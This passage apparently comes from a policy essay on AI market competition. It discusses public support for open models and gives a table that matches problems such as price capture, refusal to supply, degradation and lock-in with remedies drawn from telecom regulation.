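Governments could instead pay for open models, host them on public computers or fund tests that show which ones are good enough for medicine or law. The tests cost least and would help the many businesses that avoid open models because they cannot judge their quality. Keeping a public model near the frontier would mean paying for a new one every few months. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models can solve the problem alone, because developers still need chips and clouds that a few companies control. Their objection is fair, but many companies host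 the popular open models, so a refusal by any one host does much less harm.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Diagnosis | Remedy with the best record | Condition that made it work | Main cost for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price capture: the provider takes most of the developer's profit | Easier switching to other suppliers, as with mobile numbers | Several good suppliers, and a quick move | Weaker commitments and smaller discounts |
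| Refusal: the provider cuts off a rival | A right to connect that depends on an independent safety test, as after *Carterfone*, with a notice period added | Published standards that the supplier did not control | Audits, and a risk that the test misses misuse |
| Refusal by a lasting sole supplier | Full separation with equal connections, as at AT&T | A monopoly that lasted for years, and a clear boundary | Double markups, lost joint development and less money for training |
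| Degradation: rivals get slower service or later models | A separate division that supplies everyone on the same terms, as at Openreach | A simple product, and a credible threat of something harsher | Delays for the provider's own products, and continuing supervision |
| Lock-in: moving costs too much | Portable data and records with a short deadline, as with mobile numbers | A transfer within days | Easier copying of the provider's model |
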